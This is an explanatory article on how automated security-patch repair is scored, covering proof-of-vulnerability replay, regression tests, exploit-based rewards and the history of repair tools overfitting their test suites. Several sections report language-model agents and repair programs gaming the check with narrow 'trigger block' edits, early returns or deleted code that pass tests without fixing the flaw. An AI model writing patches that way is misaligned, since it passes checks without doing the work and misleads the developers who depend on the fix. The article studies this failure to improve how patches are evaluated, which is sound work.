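# Automatic Rewards for Security Patches and the Problem of Test-Suite Overfitting

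## Security patches and the automatic check that rewards them

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to leak stored passwords, run their own code, or crash the program. A security patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw. Automated tools now search open-source software for flaws continuously, but people still do most of the fixing, and *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min et al., 2026) describes this manual work as the bottleneck. Researchers have therefore built tools that write patches too, a field called automated vulnerability repair. *SoK* (Hu, Li et al., 2025), a survey of the field, collects 64 such tools and divides their work into three steps: analysing the flaw, generating a candidate patch, and validating it.

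Validation determines which patch a tool gives to a developer. If the tool is a language model still in training, the result can also serve as the model's reward. The usual method, called the basic check here, is to run the known attack and the project's own tests against the patched program, and accept the patch if the attack no longer works and the tests still pass.

Repair usually starts from an input that makes a flawed program misbehave in a way a machine can detect. Such an input is a proof of vulnerability, or PoV, which many papers call a proof of concept. It often comes from a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of mutated inputs and records the ones that cause failures. A PoV only makes sense together with the code that receives it. Most large programs have no single entry point for raw bytes, so developers write a fuzzing harness, a small piece of code that passes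 a block of bytes to one part of the program. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for fully automatic security systems, a PoV meant an input that triggers the vulnerability under a given harness, as Kim and colleagues explain.

Many memory errors don't crash the program, so a script needs help to detect them. A C program that writes forty bytes past the end of an array may keep running for hours with corrupted data. A sanitizer is instrumentation that the compiler adds to a program, such as checks around every memory access. It stops the program at the first illegal operation and reports what went wrong and where. AddressSanitizer catches out-of-bounds accesses and uses of freed memory, and UBSan catches operations that the C language leaves undefined. With these tools, a script can tell whether an attack worked, at least for the kinds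 of error they cover. A flaw that lets one customer read another customer's invoices corrupts no memory, and neither sanitizer will detect it.

Regression tests are a project's existing tests, which developers rerun after each change to check that they have not broken anything that used to work. The assertions in those tests and the sanitizer are both oracles, meaning that they decide whether an observed outcome is right. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audit how studies support their claims of correctness. They list existing assertions, new tests, reference implementations and human reviewers as possible oracles, and ask that every evaluation state which of them it used. The basic check uses the sanitizer (or a plain crash) to judge security and the project's existing assertions to judge functionality.

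In reinforcement learning, the model receives a task, here a code repository with a known flaw, and samples a number of candidate patches. A program scores each patch. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring patches more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this over many tasks. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and $R(p)$ is the score of patch $p$, the procedure pushes $\theta$ towards larger values of the average score, $\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\theta}[R(p)]$. It uses only the score, not the reason a patch earned it, so a great deal depends on the scoring program. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a Xiaomi language model, states that a verifier used as the reward must be accurate, deterministic and light on compute, in the context of a related task where the model learns to construct PoVs. The basic check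 for patches takes little compute and, with some care, is close to deterministic, but its main weakness is accuracy.

### What the check does, in order

The check takes as input the flawed source code, a candidate patch, the PoV with its harness, and the project's regression tests. Written as a formula, it is a product of pass/fail terms, each of which is 0 or 1:

$$R(p) = B(p)\cdot V(p)\cdot T(p)$$

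$$V(p)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{replay } i \text{ of the PoV ends without the fault}],\qquad T(p)=\prod_{t\in T_0}\mathbf{1}[t \text{ passes on the patched program}]$$

Here $B(p)$ is 1 if the patch applies to the source and the result builds, $n$ is the number of times the script replays the PoV, and $T_0$ is the set of regression tests that passed on the original code. Because the terms multiply, any failure makes the product 0, so the script can stop at the first one.

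A patch is a text file that lists lines to delete and lines to add, with a few unchanged lines around them to mark the place. If those unchanged lines do not match the source, the patch does not apply and the score is 0. If it applies, the script compiles the project with the sanitizer switched on. The build check $B$ shows only that the patch is valid code in this project, not that it fixes the flaw. The check is still necessary because a program that failed to build cannot crash, and a carelessly written script could count the absence of a crash as a successful repair.

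Next the script replays the PoV. This tests one input, through one harness, in a program built with one set of sanitizer checks. If the flawed function also has a caller that the harness never reaches, the replay does not test that caller. A clean replay is also meaningless unless the PoV triggers the fault in the *unpatched* program in the same environment, which is easy to forget to check. When Hu and colleagues built Vul4C, a collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities for comparing repair tools, they rebuilt 178 vulnerable programs and ran the published exploits against them, using sanitizers to judge success. They dropped 34 because the exploit did not work. An empty patch would have passed the replay on those 34.

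Some faults are intermittent because they depend on how the operating system schedules two threads or where a block of memory lands. If a fault appears in a fraction $q$ of runs, a patch that has no effect on it will pass $n$ independent replays with probability $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.3$, such a patch passes one replay 70% of the time and ten replays about 3% of the time, and it takes thirteen replays to get below 1%. This calculation optimistically assumes that the patch doesn't change $q$, but a patch that merely slows one thread down can make the fault much rarer without removing it. Wu and colleagues say an evaluation should record repeated executions, along with skipped tests, errors and timeouts.

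The regression tests come last. They are restricted to $T_0$ because large projects often have a few tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw, and no patch should lose its reward over those. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses the same restriction in a reward for repairing ordinary programming-contest code. That reward is 0 if the program still fails the target test or if the repair breaks any test that the buggy program passed, and 1 otherwise. Replacing the target test with a PoV and a sanitizer gives very nearly the basic check.

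$T$ measures only what the tests assert, and only if the script reads their results correctly. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches of three early repair systems and found what they call weak proxies. These were acceptance tests that checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, the conventional signal for "no error", regardless of its output. Wu and colleagues add, from the same body of work, that in the PHP project the patched interpreter was used to help decide whether its own tests passed.

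Often there are few tests to run. Only 68 of the 144 vulnerabilities in Vul4C come with working test cases. For the other 76, the set $T_0$ is empty, so the third term is a product over an empty set, which equals 1, and it passes every patch that reaches it. Security tests are just as scarce. Hu and colleagues point out that vulnerability repair often begins with a single exploit, rather than the set of passing and failing tests usually available for ordinary bug repair. That exploit is frequently the output of a fuzzer and hard to turn into a proper test.

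Many repair tools also use the check while searching for a patch. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compiles each edit under AddressSanitizer, replays the original PoV and reruns the test suite. If any of these fails, the verifier returns the failure output to the language model, which tries again, for up to 150 turns. The run ends at the first patch that passes everything, so rerunning the same check on that patch gives no new information about whether it is right. Wu and colleagues' central distinction is between checks that are visible during the search and evidence that the evaluator reserves for the final assessment.

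### One flaw and three patches

A small example shows how a bad patch can pass the check. A server handles several types of packet, including echo packets, which it answers by sending the same data back. The protocol allows at most 256 bytes of data in an echo packet.

```c
int handle_echo(const unsigned char *data, size_t len)
{
    unsigned char buf[256];
    memcpy(buf, data, len);        /* nothing limits len */
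    return send_reply(buf, len);
}
```

The function copies `len` bytes into a 256-byte buffer, and the attacker chooses `len`. The PoV is an echo packet with `len = 300`. It writes 44 bytes past the end of the buffer, and AddressSanitizer stops the program and reports a stack buffer overflow. The project has many regression tests for its other packet types but none for this one.

Each of the following patches inserts one line above the `memcpy`.

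| | Line inserted | `len` = 200 | `len` = 300 (the PoV) | `len` = 301 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | none | reply | overflow | overflow | 0 |
| Patch A | `if (len > 256) return -1;` | reply | rejected | rejected | 1 |
| Patch B | `if (len == 300) return -1;` | reply | rejected | **overflow** | 1 |
| Patch C | `return 0;` | **no reply** | no reply | no reply | 1 |

All three patches apply and build. None overflows on the PoV, and all pass the regression tests, since no test sends an echo packet. Only patch A is correct. Patch B handles only the packet that the check replays. If the length field is two bytes wide, 65,279 lengths overflow the original buffer and patch B stops one of them, so an attacker can get past it by adding a byte. Patch C is safe, but it stops the server from answering echo packets.

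Real tools produce patches similar to patch B, though nobody writes one in quite that form on purpose. Wang and colleagues sorted the patches of OpenAI's Codex, a commercial coding agent (running GPT-5.2), and found three that they call trigger blocks, narrow edits that suppress the observed failure without enforcing the general rule. Patches like C are even more familiar. While Kim and colleagues were developing their system, some of its agents produced patches quickly by removing a function or returning early, and these patches often passed when a project had few functional tests. Because the system submitted the first passing patch, they moved those agents later in the queue.

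### Plausible and correct

A patch that passes the basic check is called *plausible*. Qi and colleagues used the term for patches that give correct outputs on every input in the validation suite, and it has been standard in the repair literature since. It is deliberately weaker than *correct*, which describes a patch that removes the flaw for every input and keeps the intended behaviour.

Researchers agree less on the meaning of "correct" than on that of "plausible". *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) counts a patch as correct if it "fixes and only fixes the bug". *ComPass* (2026), a paper on telling good patches from bad ones, requires a correct patch to be both plausible and semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix. Equivalence is easier to judge because there is a developer's patch to compare with, but the comparison has to concern behaviour,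 not wording. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, in which 45 differed in their text from the developers' patches and some changed a different place in the code. The developer's patch may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues point to earlier studies in which a significant fraction of developers' patches treated a symptom and left the underlying defect, so the reviewers in their own study used the developer's patch as a reference and not as the truth.

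Any such definition depends heavily on the program's intended behaviour. Patch A is correct because the protocol caps echo data at 256 bytes. If the protocol allowed 1,024, patch A would still remove the overflow but would also refuse legitimate traffic, and the right fix would be a bigger buffer with a check against the bigger limit. The C function is the same in both cases, so whether patch A is correct depends on the protocol specification, which the automatic check does not use.

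The check can be wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* occurs when it passes an incorrect patch $p$, so that $R(p)=1$, as it does with patches B and C. A *false rejection* occurs when it fails a correct patch.

False rejections are rarer, at least in theory. Wang and colleagues describe replay-based checks as "complete but not sound", terms from the theory of programming languages. A sound check would guarantee that a program which passes never shows the forbidden behaviour, and replay cannot guarantee that. A complete check is, roughly, one that good programs pass. In practice some good patches fail anyway. A test that passes or fails at random may fail on the scored run. An old test may have recorded the flawed behaviour as the expected one. For example, if someone had written a test that sends 260 bytes and waits for an echo, patch A would score 0. The PoV may also trigger a second,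 unrelated flaw once the patch removes the first. This is plausible because *MiMo-V2.6* describes dozens of reachable crash paths in complex C and C++ projects.

The literature focuses mainly on false acceptances. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair tool's patch for the PHP interpreter that made a built-in function raise an error on a mixture of numbers and strings that the language accepts. The patch passed both the PoV replay and PHP's existing tests. Across three repair tools, running on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, more than 40% of the patches that passed the basic check failed the tests the maintainers had added with their own fix.

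That last figure is a share of *accepted* patches, which is a different quantity from the share of *wrong* patches that the check lets through. Take 100 candidate patches, of which 20 are correct and 80 wrong, and suppose the check accepts all 20 correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. It has caught three wrong patches in four, and half of what it accepted is still wrong. More generally, if a fraction $\gamma$ of candidates is correct, the check accepts wrong patches at rate $\alpha$, and it rejects correct ones at rate $\beta$, then the wrong share among accepted patches is

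$$\frac{\alpha(1-\gamma)}{\alpha(1-\gamma)+(1-\beta)\gamma}.$$

The result depends on $\gamma$, which reflects how good the patch writer already is and how hard the flaws are. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the check looks reliable when a strong model patches easy flaws and poor when a weak model patches hard ones. Applying a percentage from one study to another model or set of vulnerabilities therefore requires considerable caution.

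### Why this check, and what else there is

Yu and colleagues sorted 24 earlier repair systems by how their builders had validated patches. Thirteen used tests, of which eight ran both the PoV and the project's functional suite, and five ran only the PoV, which amounts to deleting $T$ from the formula. Another eight relied on experts who compared the result with the developer's patch or judged it directly, and three used a similarity score.

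The tests are popular because they run without a person and need no reference patch, which does not exist for a newly found flaw. They also resemble continuous integration, the practice in which mature software projects automatically run their existing tests on every proposed change before merging it. A patch that passes the basic check has therefore met much the same standard as one from a human contributor. However, the human contributor usually understood the flaw and was trying to fix it, and the check requires neither. Fuzzing has made the approach easier still, because services such as OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects, deliver the PoV along with the bug.

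Similarity scoring compares the text of a candidate patch with that of the developer's patch. Exact match requires identical characters, BLEU-4 counts overlapping runs of up to four tokens, and CodeBLEU also compares the syntax tree and how data moves through the code. All three are automatic and fast, but none runs the program. In the echo example, `if (len > 300) return -1;` differs from patch A by a single number and would score very well, yet it lets the PoV through, because 300 is not greater than 300. The basic check gives it 0. A correct patch that put the length check in the function's caller would share almost no text with patch A and would score badly. Yu and colleagues argue more generally that patches with high similarity scores may still fail when tested against the PoV. Similarity scoring has survived mainly where the code could not be run. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*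 (2026), a survey of training rewards, recommends execution as the primary reward wherever patches are testable, and similarity for vulnerability repair when execution signals are unavailable.

Another way to check a patch is static analysis, which does not run the program. A scanner goes over the patched source again, or a constraint solver tries to prove that the dangerous condition can no longer arise. In principle this covers inputs that nobody has thought to test. Hu and colleagues found that such methods miss many remaining flaws, because the scanners' rules are limited and the number of paths through a real program grows too fast for the solver to follow them all. A language model could also judge the patch, but *MiMo-V2.6* rejected this approach for its PoV task because the judge returned different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next, which makes the reward unstable.

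Expert review is the most reliable method and the slowest. The reviewer works out the root cause (the defect in the code that makes the fault possible, which may lie far from where the program crashes) and decides whether the patch removes it. Wang and colleagues had three reviewers label every patch independently, without knowing which tool had written it, and used the majority label. However, Yu and colleagues found no published review criteria for any of the expert-reviewed systems they surveyed, which is a problem when a patch works but looks nothing like the developer's.

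The larger obstacle is time. Wang and colleagues cite 16 minutes to review each patch, so they ran the automatic checks first and sent people only the patches that passed. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge also reviewed submitted patches by hand after the competition, which is feasible with a few dozen vulnerabilities. A training run that scored 100,000 attempts would need about 26,700 hours of review at 16 minutes each, or about thirteen years of full-time work for one expert.

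## Why a working exploit proves more than a passing patch

The basic check accepts patch B in the echo example, and a single packet of 301 bytes is enough to show that it shouldn't have. The verdict and the packet that overturns it concern claims of different logical form. "This program can be attacked" means that something exists, namely at least one input on which the program does something forbidden. "This patch is correct" is a claim about every input. Write $X$ for the set of inputs an attacker could send and $F(P,x)$ for "program $P$ misbehaves on input $x$". The first claim, about the original program $P$, is

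$$\exists x\in X:\ F(P,x)$$

and the security half of the second, about the patched program $P'$, is

$$\forall x\in X:\ \neg F(P',x).$$

The other half of correctness, that the patched program keeps its intended behaviour, is also a claim about every input.

One run settles the first claim, since anyone can send the 300-byte packet and read the sanitizer's report. The result holds whether a researcher or a fuzzer found the packet, and whether or not the finder understood the flaw. One failing run refutes the second claim, but passing runs cannot prove it unless they cover all of $X$. $X$ is rarely small. Many servers keep state between requests, so an input is really a sequence of packets, and there is no limit to the number of sequences.

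A reward for writing exploits can therefore test almost exactly what it is meant to measure, whereas a reward for writing patches tests a few points of $X$ as a proxy for the rest.

### Dijkstra's remark

Programmers usually make this point by quoting the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing serves to reveal bugs, "but never to show their absence". He also made the remark in a shorter form at a NATO conference on software engineering in Rome in October 1969.

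Dijkstra labelled the sentence a corollary of an argument about hardware. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ possible pairs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can only sample a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Yet users need every product to be right, because nobody knows in advance which few multiplications the machine will have to perform. He concluded that a black box can only be sampled, so one has to look inside it.

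His remark is thus narrower than the popular version, and more constructive. In a talk after the Rome conference, *The Programming Task Considered as an Intellectual Challenge*, he explained that looking inside a program helps because its structure can justify the step from "these cases work" to "all the others must work as well". He also doubted that the "automatic test case generators" someone had proposed in Rome would help. Fuzzers are such generators, and although they have not made programs provably correct, they have been extremely good at showing the presence of bugs. *MiMo-V2.6* puts the number of manually confirmed flaws available from OSS-Fuzz in the tens of thousands.

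Engineers in other fields infer untested cases from tested ones. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) cites the computer scientist John Rushby's explanation of why this works less well for software. A bridge behaves continuously, so a few load tests at critical points are good evidence of how it will handle the loads in between, but software behaves discontinuously. Patch B, for example, rejects a 300-byte packet but overflows on a 301-byte one, and the second result can't be predicted from the first.

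### What a run of clean tests is worth

Clean tests still carry some information, and it is easy to calculate how much. Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from some distribution $D$, and the program fails on a random draw with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

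$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 clean runs the exact value is 0.99%, so $3/n$ is a good approximation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients.

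The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of clean runs. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs in total, and lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion, or 95 years at one run per second. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that classical statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing for life-critical software.

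The security side of the basic check tests only one input, so $n$ is 1. Replaying the PoV ten times helps with intermittent faults but adds no new inputs. For a single clean run, the formula gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost no information. Even that bound is too favorable, because the PoV wasn't drawn at random. The patch writer usually had it from the start, and many tools keep editing until that particular input stops working.

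Fuzzing supplies far larger values of $n$, but practitioners have not always known what to make of them. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer formed part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme specified neither how much fuzzing was enough nor how much risk was allowable, and the company told him that the decision rested mostly on experience. He suggests borrowing from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species are still missing from the sample. A fuzzer samples inputs, and one can treat, say, each path through the code as a species. If $f_1$ is the number of species that have turned up exactly once in $n$ inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is

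$$\hat U(n)=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If no input has yet exposed an error, the first one to do so would count as a new species, so $\hat U$ is also an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. After ten million inputs with five paths seen only once, that bound is one in two million. Related formulas forecast how far it would fall with another week of fuzzing. *STADS* (2018), Böhme's longer treatment, describes a fuzzing campaign in which a cruder estimate of the chance of finding a new path was about $2\cdot10^{-8}$, or one in fifty million, after 100 hours.

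These figures hold only if the draws are independent and the fuzzer can generate the dangerous input. Draws are independent when a fuzzer ignores feedback from the program, but many efficient fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that did something interesting, so Böhme calls for methods to correct that bias. To illustrate the second condition, he describes an Android app whose flaw appears only when the battery runs low, which a fuzzer that cannot generate battery events would miss.

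### The attacker chooses the input

The more serious limit is that the rule bounds the probability of failure on a *random* input from the distribution $D$, and an attacker has no reason to choose inputs at random. Security depends on whether any bad input exists, however improbable it is under $D$.

If a test generator picks lengths uniformly from the 65,536 that a two-byte field allows, patch B overflows on more than 99% of them, so the first test will almost certainly expose it. If the tests instead replay recorded traffic from well-behaved clients, no packet exceeds 256 bytes, and patch B passes all of them, just as patch A does, whether there are 300 tests or three million. The 1% bound is then true of both patches, because an ordinary client will hardly ever see a failure.

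Even a good generator does not fix this. Suppose a patch rejects every length above 256 except 40,000, because somebody left a debugging exception in the code. Under uniform sampling, a test hits the bad length once in 65,536 draws on average, so 300 tests miss it 99.5% of the time. The tester then reports a failure probability of at most 1%, which is correct, and the true value is far below that, at about 0.0015%. But an attacker who reads the source can send one packet of 40,000 bytes and succeed every time.

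Anderson and Needham discuss this problem in *Programming Satan's Computer* for cryptographic protocols, which computers use to identify each other. These protocols may have only two to five messages, yet people still find bugs in well-known ones years after publication. Anderson and Needham blame the hostile opponent, who can alter messages at will, making things go wrong at the worst possible moment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", where a program has to survive random errors and mistakes, which is the setting the $3/n$ rule applies to.

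A fuzzing campaign that finds no failure still has some value against certain real attackers. In Böhme's reading, the residual risk estimated from the campaign applies to an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer and no more resources than the tester. A company worried about people running off-the-shelf fuzzers against its product can use that estimate. It is much less useful against someone who studies the patch, because a published patch shows exactly where the flaw was.

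### How exploit checks go wrong

People usually want to conclude more from a single run than it proves. One run proves only the narrow existence claim that a particular input made a particular build of the program, under a particular harness, perform an operation that the sanitizer forbids.

It may matter which flaw an input triggered, because an input that crashes a large C program is not necessarily a PoV for the flaw in question. When Wang and colleagues used a fuzzer to turn one PoV into a family of related crashing inputs, a few of those inputs could trigger some other bug, so their system gives less weight to functions that appear in only a minority of the crashes. A crash from the wrong bug is still a success if the task is to find any flaw, but it is a false acceptance if the task is to reproduce a given one.

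They may also want to know whether an attacker could exploit the bug behind the crash. The version of the echo server that customers run has no sanitizer, so the 44 extra bytes overwrite whatever lies beyond the buffer, possibly including the function's return address. An attacker who controls that address may be able to run their own code. However, many compilers place a secret value in front of the return address and add a check that aborts the program if the value has changed. The attacker can then still crash the server, which is harmful in itself, but needs another technique to take it over.

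The harness can also produce misleading results. Suppose it calls `handle_echo` directly, while in the real server an earlier layer drops every packet longer than 256 bytes. The sanitizer correctly reports an overflow, but nobody on the network can trigger it. Checks that require more of the exploit make this kind of mistake less likely. In capture-the-flag competitions, for example, the organisers hide a secret string on a target system and award points only to contestants who report it, so a contestant who scores must have broken in unless the string leaked some other way.

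A failed attempt, however, reveals little about the program. The attacker may have been unskilled or out of time, or the attack may have worked without the oracle recognising it. Böhme's example is privilege escalation, in which a user gains rights they should not have, and which a fuzzer can trigger without detecting. Failing to find an exploit is therefore evidence for the universal claim that no attack works, but it has the same weaknesses as a clean test run.

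The asymmetry also holds for intermittent faults. One crash with a sanitizer report establishes that the fault exists, but a program that still has the fault may not crash on every replay, so it takes many clean replays to make a lucky pass unlikely.

### The exploit reward in MiMo-V2.6

One of the rewards Xiaomi used to train *MiMo-V2.6* is designed to check that the model has triggered the intended bug and not a different one. The model receives a project's source code, the compiled harness and a description of a known flaw, and must construct an input that triggers the flaw. A checker then uses simple string matching to compare the resulting crash with a reference sanitizer report. The model earns the reward only if the crash matches the report in both the type of vulnerability, such as a heap buffer overflow, and the location, defined as the topmost stack frame belonging to the project.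 A stack frame is an entry in the list of functions that were active when the program stopped.

The frame has to belong to the project to help distinguish one flaw from another. In the echo server, the illegal write happens inside `memcpy`, a standard library function that almost every C program uses, so thousands of unrelated flaws would share that frame. The first frame in the project's own code, `handle_echo`, is much more specific.

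Xiaomi rejected two alternatives. One was using a language model as judge, because its verdicts were unstable. The other was comparison with the fixed program, the method used by CyberGym, a benchmark that tests AI agents on reproducing known vulnerabilities. CyberGym accepts a PoV if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. This method depends on the developers' patch being correct. If the patch is incomplete, some correct PoVs crash both versions and are rejected. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also change the result.

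Suppose the echo server's developers had shipped patch B as the official fix, and a model submitted each of the following inputs as a PoV for the overflow.

| Input the model submits | Right answer | Comparison with the fixed program | Type and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo packet, 300 bytes | accept | accept | accept |
| Echo packet, 301 bytes | accept | **reject** | accept |
| Packet that crashes a logging function, which the fixed version happens to have dropped | reject | **accept** | reject |
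| Packet that triggers a second, separate stack overflow in `handle_echo` | reject | reject | **accept** |

The score in the second row is perverse. The 301-byte packet is a valid PoV that also proves the official fix doesn't work, so it is more useful to a developer than the 300-byte packet, yet it scores 0. In reinforcement learning, training on that wrong score then makes the model less likely to produce such inputs.

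The last row shows a weakness of Xiaomi's own rule. The rule can also fail in the opposite direction, giving no reward to a PoV that reaches the defect but crashes in a different function. This can happen, for example, when a program frees a block of memory too early and several functions use it later. Xiaomi does not give an error rate for the rule, so it is hard to know how much either problem matters in practice.

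It does, however, reduce the second problem by wording the task more precisely. The description given to the model comes from the same sanitizer report and names the exact crash type and the function where the crash must occur. CyberGym's descriptions, which a language model wrote, are by Xiaomi's account often too broad ("buffer overflow in libxml2") or wrong. With the precise wording, a crash in another function doesn't complete the task. Trainers can narrow an exploit task until one run can decide whether the model succeeded, and the narrowed task still teaches a useful skill. This doesn't work for patches. One run can also decide the task "Write a change after which this input no longer crashes the program", but patch B solves that task perfectly.

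### An exploit against a patch

An exploit can also show that a patch has failed. If an input still triggers the old flaw in the patched program, it doesn't matter how many tests the patch passed or how reputable its writer is. The 301-byte packet still triggers the flaw after patch B is applied.

A crash must be related to the patch to count against it, and running the new input on the original program usually shows whether it is. If both versions crash with the same type of error in the same function, the patch very probably left the flaw in place. If only the patched version crashes, the patch introduced a new fault, which also disqualifies it. If both crash somewhere else, the cause may be an unrelated bug or the same defect showing up in another place, and a person may have to look.

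When a reward script gives a patch a score of 0 and a working exploit accompanies it, that score is far more trustworthy than a score of 1. A score of 1 remains provisional as long as someone might still find a counterexample, and some validation methods deliberately search for one.

### Where the asymmetry shrinks

Dijkstra's "never" does not hold when the set of inputs is small enough for a tester to try them all. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes this exception to his remark, since exhaustive testing of a function with finitely many inputs is a proof. Even his multiplier could now be tested this way. A processor core that checks a billion products per second would get through the $2^{54}$ pairs in about seven months, and a thousand such cores would need five hours. For two 64-bit integers, though, the same thousand cores would need around $10^{19}$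 years.

Patch A is an easy case. There are 65,536 possible lengths, and a harness that runs a thousand of them per second can test them all in just over a minute. The packet's contents can't be tested this way, since 256 bytes can take too many values. But the copy moves the bytes without examining them, so their values cannot affect whether it overflows. Dijkstra had this kind of reasoning in mind, from the structure of the code to the untested cases. Taken further, it makes the runs unnecessary, because the function returns before the copy if `len` is above 256, and otherwise copies at most 256 bytes into a 256-byte buffer.

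Formal proof extends such reasoning to programs too large for a person to follow case by case. At the Rome conference, Lucas, of IBM's Vienna laboratory, reported that work on a proof had exposed a storage allocation error in a PL/I compiler that neither the compiler's writers nor the product tests had found. Hoare, another participant, suggested using tests to establish the base cases of an inductive proof and the proof to cover the rest. A proof can establish the universal claim, but Böhme notes that a program can be proven correct only relative to its specification, much as a clean fuzzing campaign counts only for the errors the sanitizer recognises. For example, a proof that patch A never overflows the buffer does not show that 256 bytes is the right limit.

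A programming language can also rule out a class of flaw in advance. In a memory-safe language such as Java, or Rust outside sections marked unsafe, the compiler and the running program together enforce the bounds of every array. The 300-byte packet would cause an error during the copy and overwrite nothing. The language and its compiler then support the claim that no input makes this code write past the end of a buffer, and nobody needs to sample inputs. The guarantee covers only the safe code, and many programs in these languages call libraries written in C. The packet might still bring the server down if the program doesn't handle the error. A memory-safe program can also show one customer another customer's invoices as easily as a C program can, until somebody specifies who may see which invoice and checks the code against that rule.

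## How repair programs overfit their test suites

Long before language models wrote patches, repair programs chose them mainly by their test results. The early programs targeted ordinary bugs, such as wrong outputs and crashes, and their builders usually counted a bug as fixed once the project's tests passed. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), hardly anyone before 2015 measured success by whether a patch produced the behaviour developers intended. Several groups then went back over the patches and found that most of those they examined were wrong.

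### Generate and validate

Many repair programs use a method called generate-and-validate. The program receives buggy source code and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. The other tests pass and show what the repair should preserve. The program generates many candidate patches, runs the tests on each, and normally stops at the first one that passes them all.

GenProg, a tool for C programs, is the example later studies returned to most. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. GenProg first records which statements the failing tests execute, since the bug is probably in one of them. It then makes a population of random variants of the program, only by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that logic a programmer got wrong in one place is probably right in another.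 Each variant's score is a weighted count of the tests it passes. Variants with high scores are more likely to survive into the next round, where GenProg recombines and mutates them. The search ends when a variant passes every test or time runs out.

In a 2012 paper, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for eight dollars each. The bugs came from large open-source programs such as the PHP and Python interpreters. Papers on two later tools reported similar success. RSRepair, which replaces GenProg's genetic search with a random one, patched all 24 of the bugs its builders tried, a subset of GenProg's 55. AE, which tries candidate patches in a fixed order, patched 54 of the 105.

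### Rechecking the patches

The builders of all three tools had published their patches, so Qi and colleagues could apply them, rebuild the programs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. They then analysed every patch that produced the correct outputs.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible, and equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
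| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

Most of the patches failed at the first step because the original test scripts checked only weak proxies for correct behavior. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only the exit code, which let through 137 bad patches out of 155. The PHP script checked only the upper eight bits of the status code that the operating system returns. Those bits are 0 when a program dies of a segmentation fault, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could pass. In addition, 36 of the 105 listed bugs were actually deliberate changes by the developers to what the program did.

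With the scripts corrected, the remaining problem was that the tests covered too little. Nearly all the plausible patches were equivalent to deleting a single statement or block, or inserting a single `return` or `exit`. This typically happened when one test exercised a broken feature and no other test used that feature. For example, suppose a safety check sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and one test fails as a result. If no test covers a case where the check should fire, a patch that removes it passes every test. One libtiff patch removed an integer overflow check in this way and reopened a security hole from an earlier version. Other patches left programs unable to do routine tasks such as decompressing files.

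The result also casts doubt on an earlier study, in which people maintained GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising given that most of the patches only delete code.

Kali is a repair tool built to test how much GenProg's search contributed. It can only remove functionality, by forcing an `if` to always take one branch, inserting a `return`, or deleting a statement, and it tries these edits on the 500 most suspicious statements in the program. Kali produced plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3. The corresponding counts were 18 and 2 for GenProg, 10 and 2 for RSRepair, and 27 and 3 for AE. GenProg's search therefore did no better than systematic deletion, even though GenProg needed to be told which source file to patch and Kali did not.

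Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches in an experiment by Qi and colleagues. They wrote a test to expose each wrong patch, added these tests to the suites and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests against those as well, GenProg produced no patches.

They give two possible reasons. GenProg's space of possible edits may contain almost no correct patches. A richer system called SPR could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. The score may also fail to guide the search. Most of the bugs had a single failing test, so the unpatched program already passed every test but one, and there was no intermediate score to show that a variant was closer to a fix.

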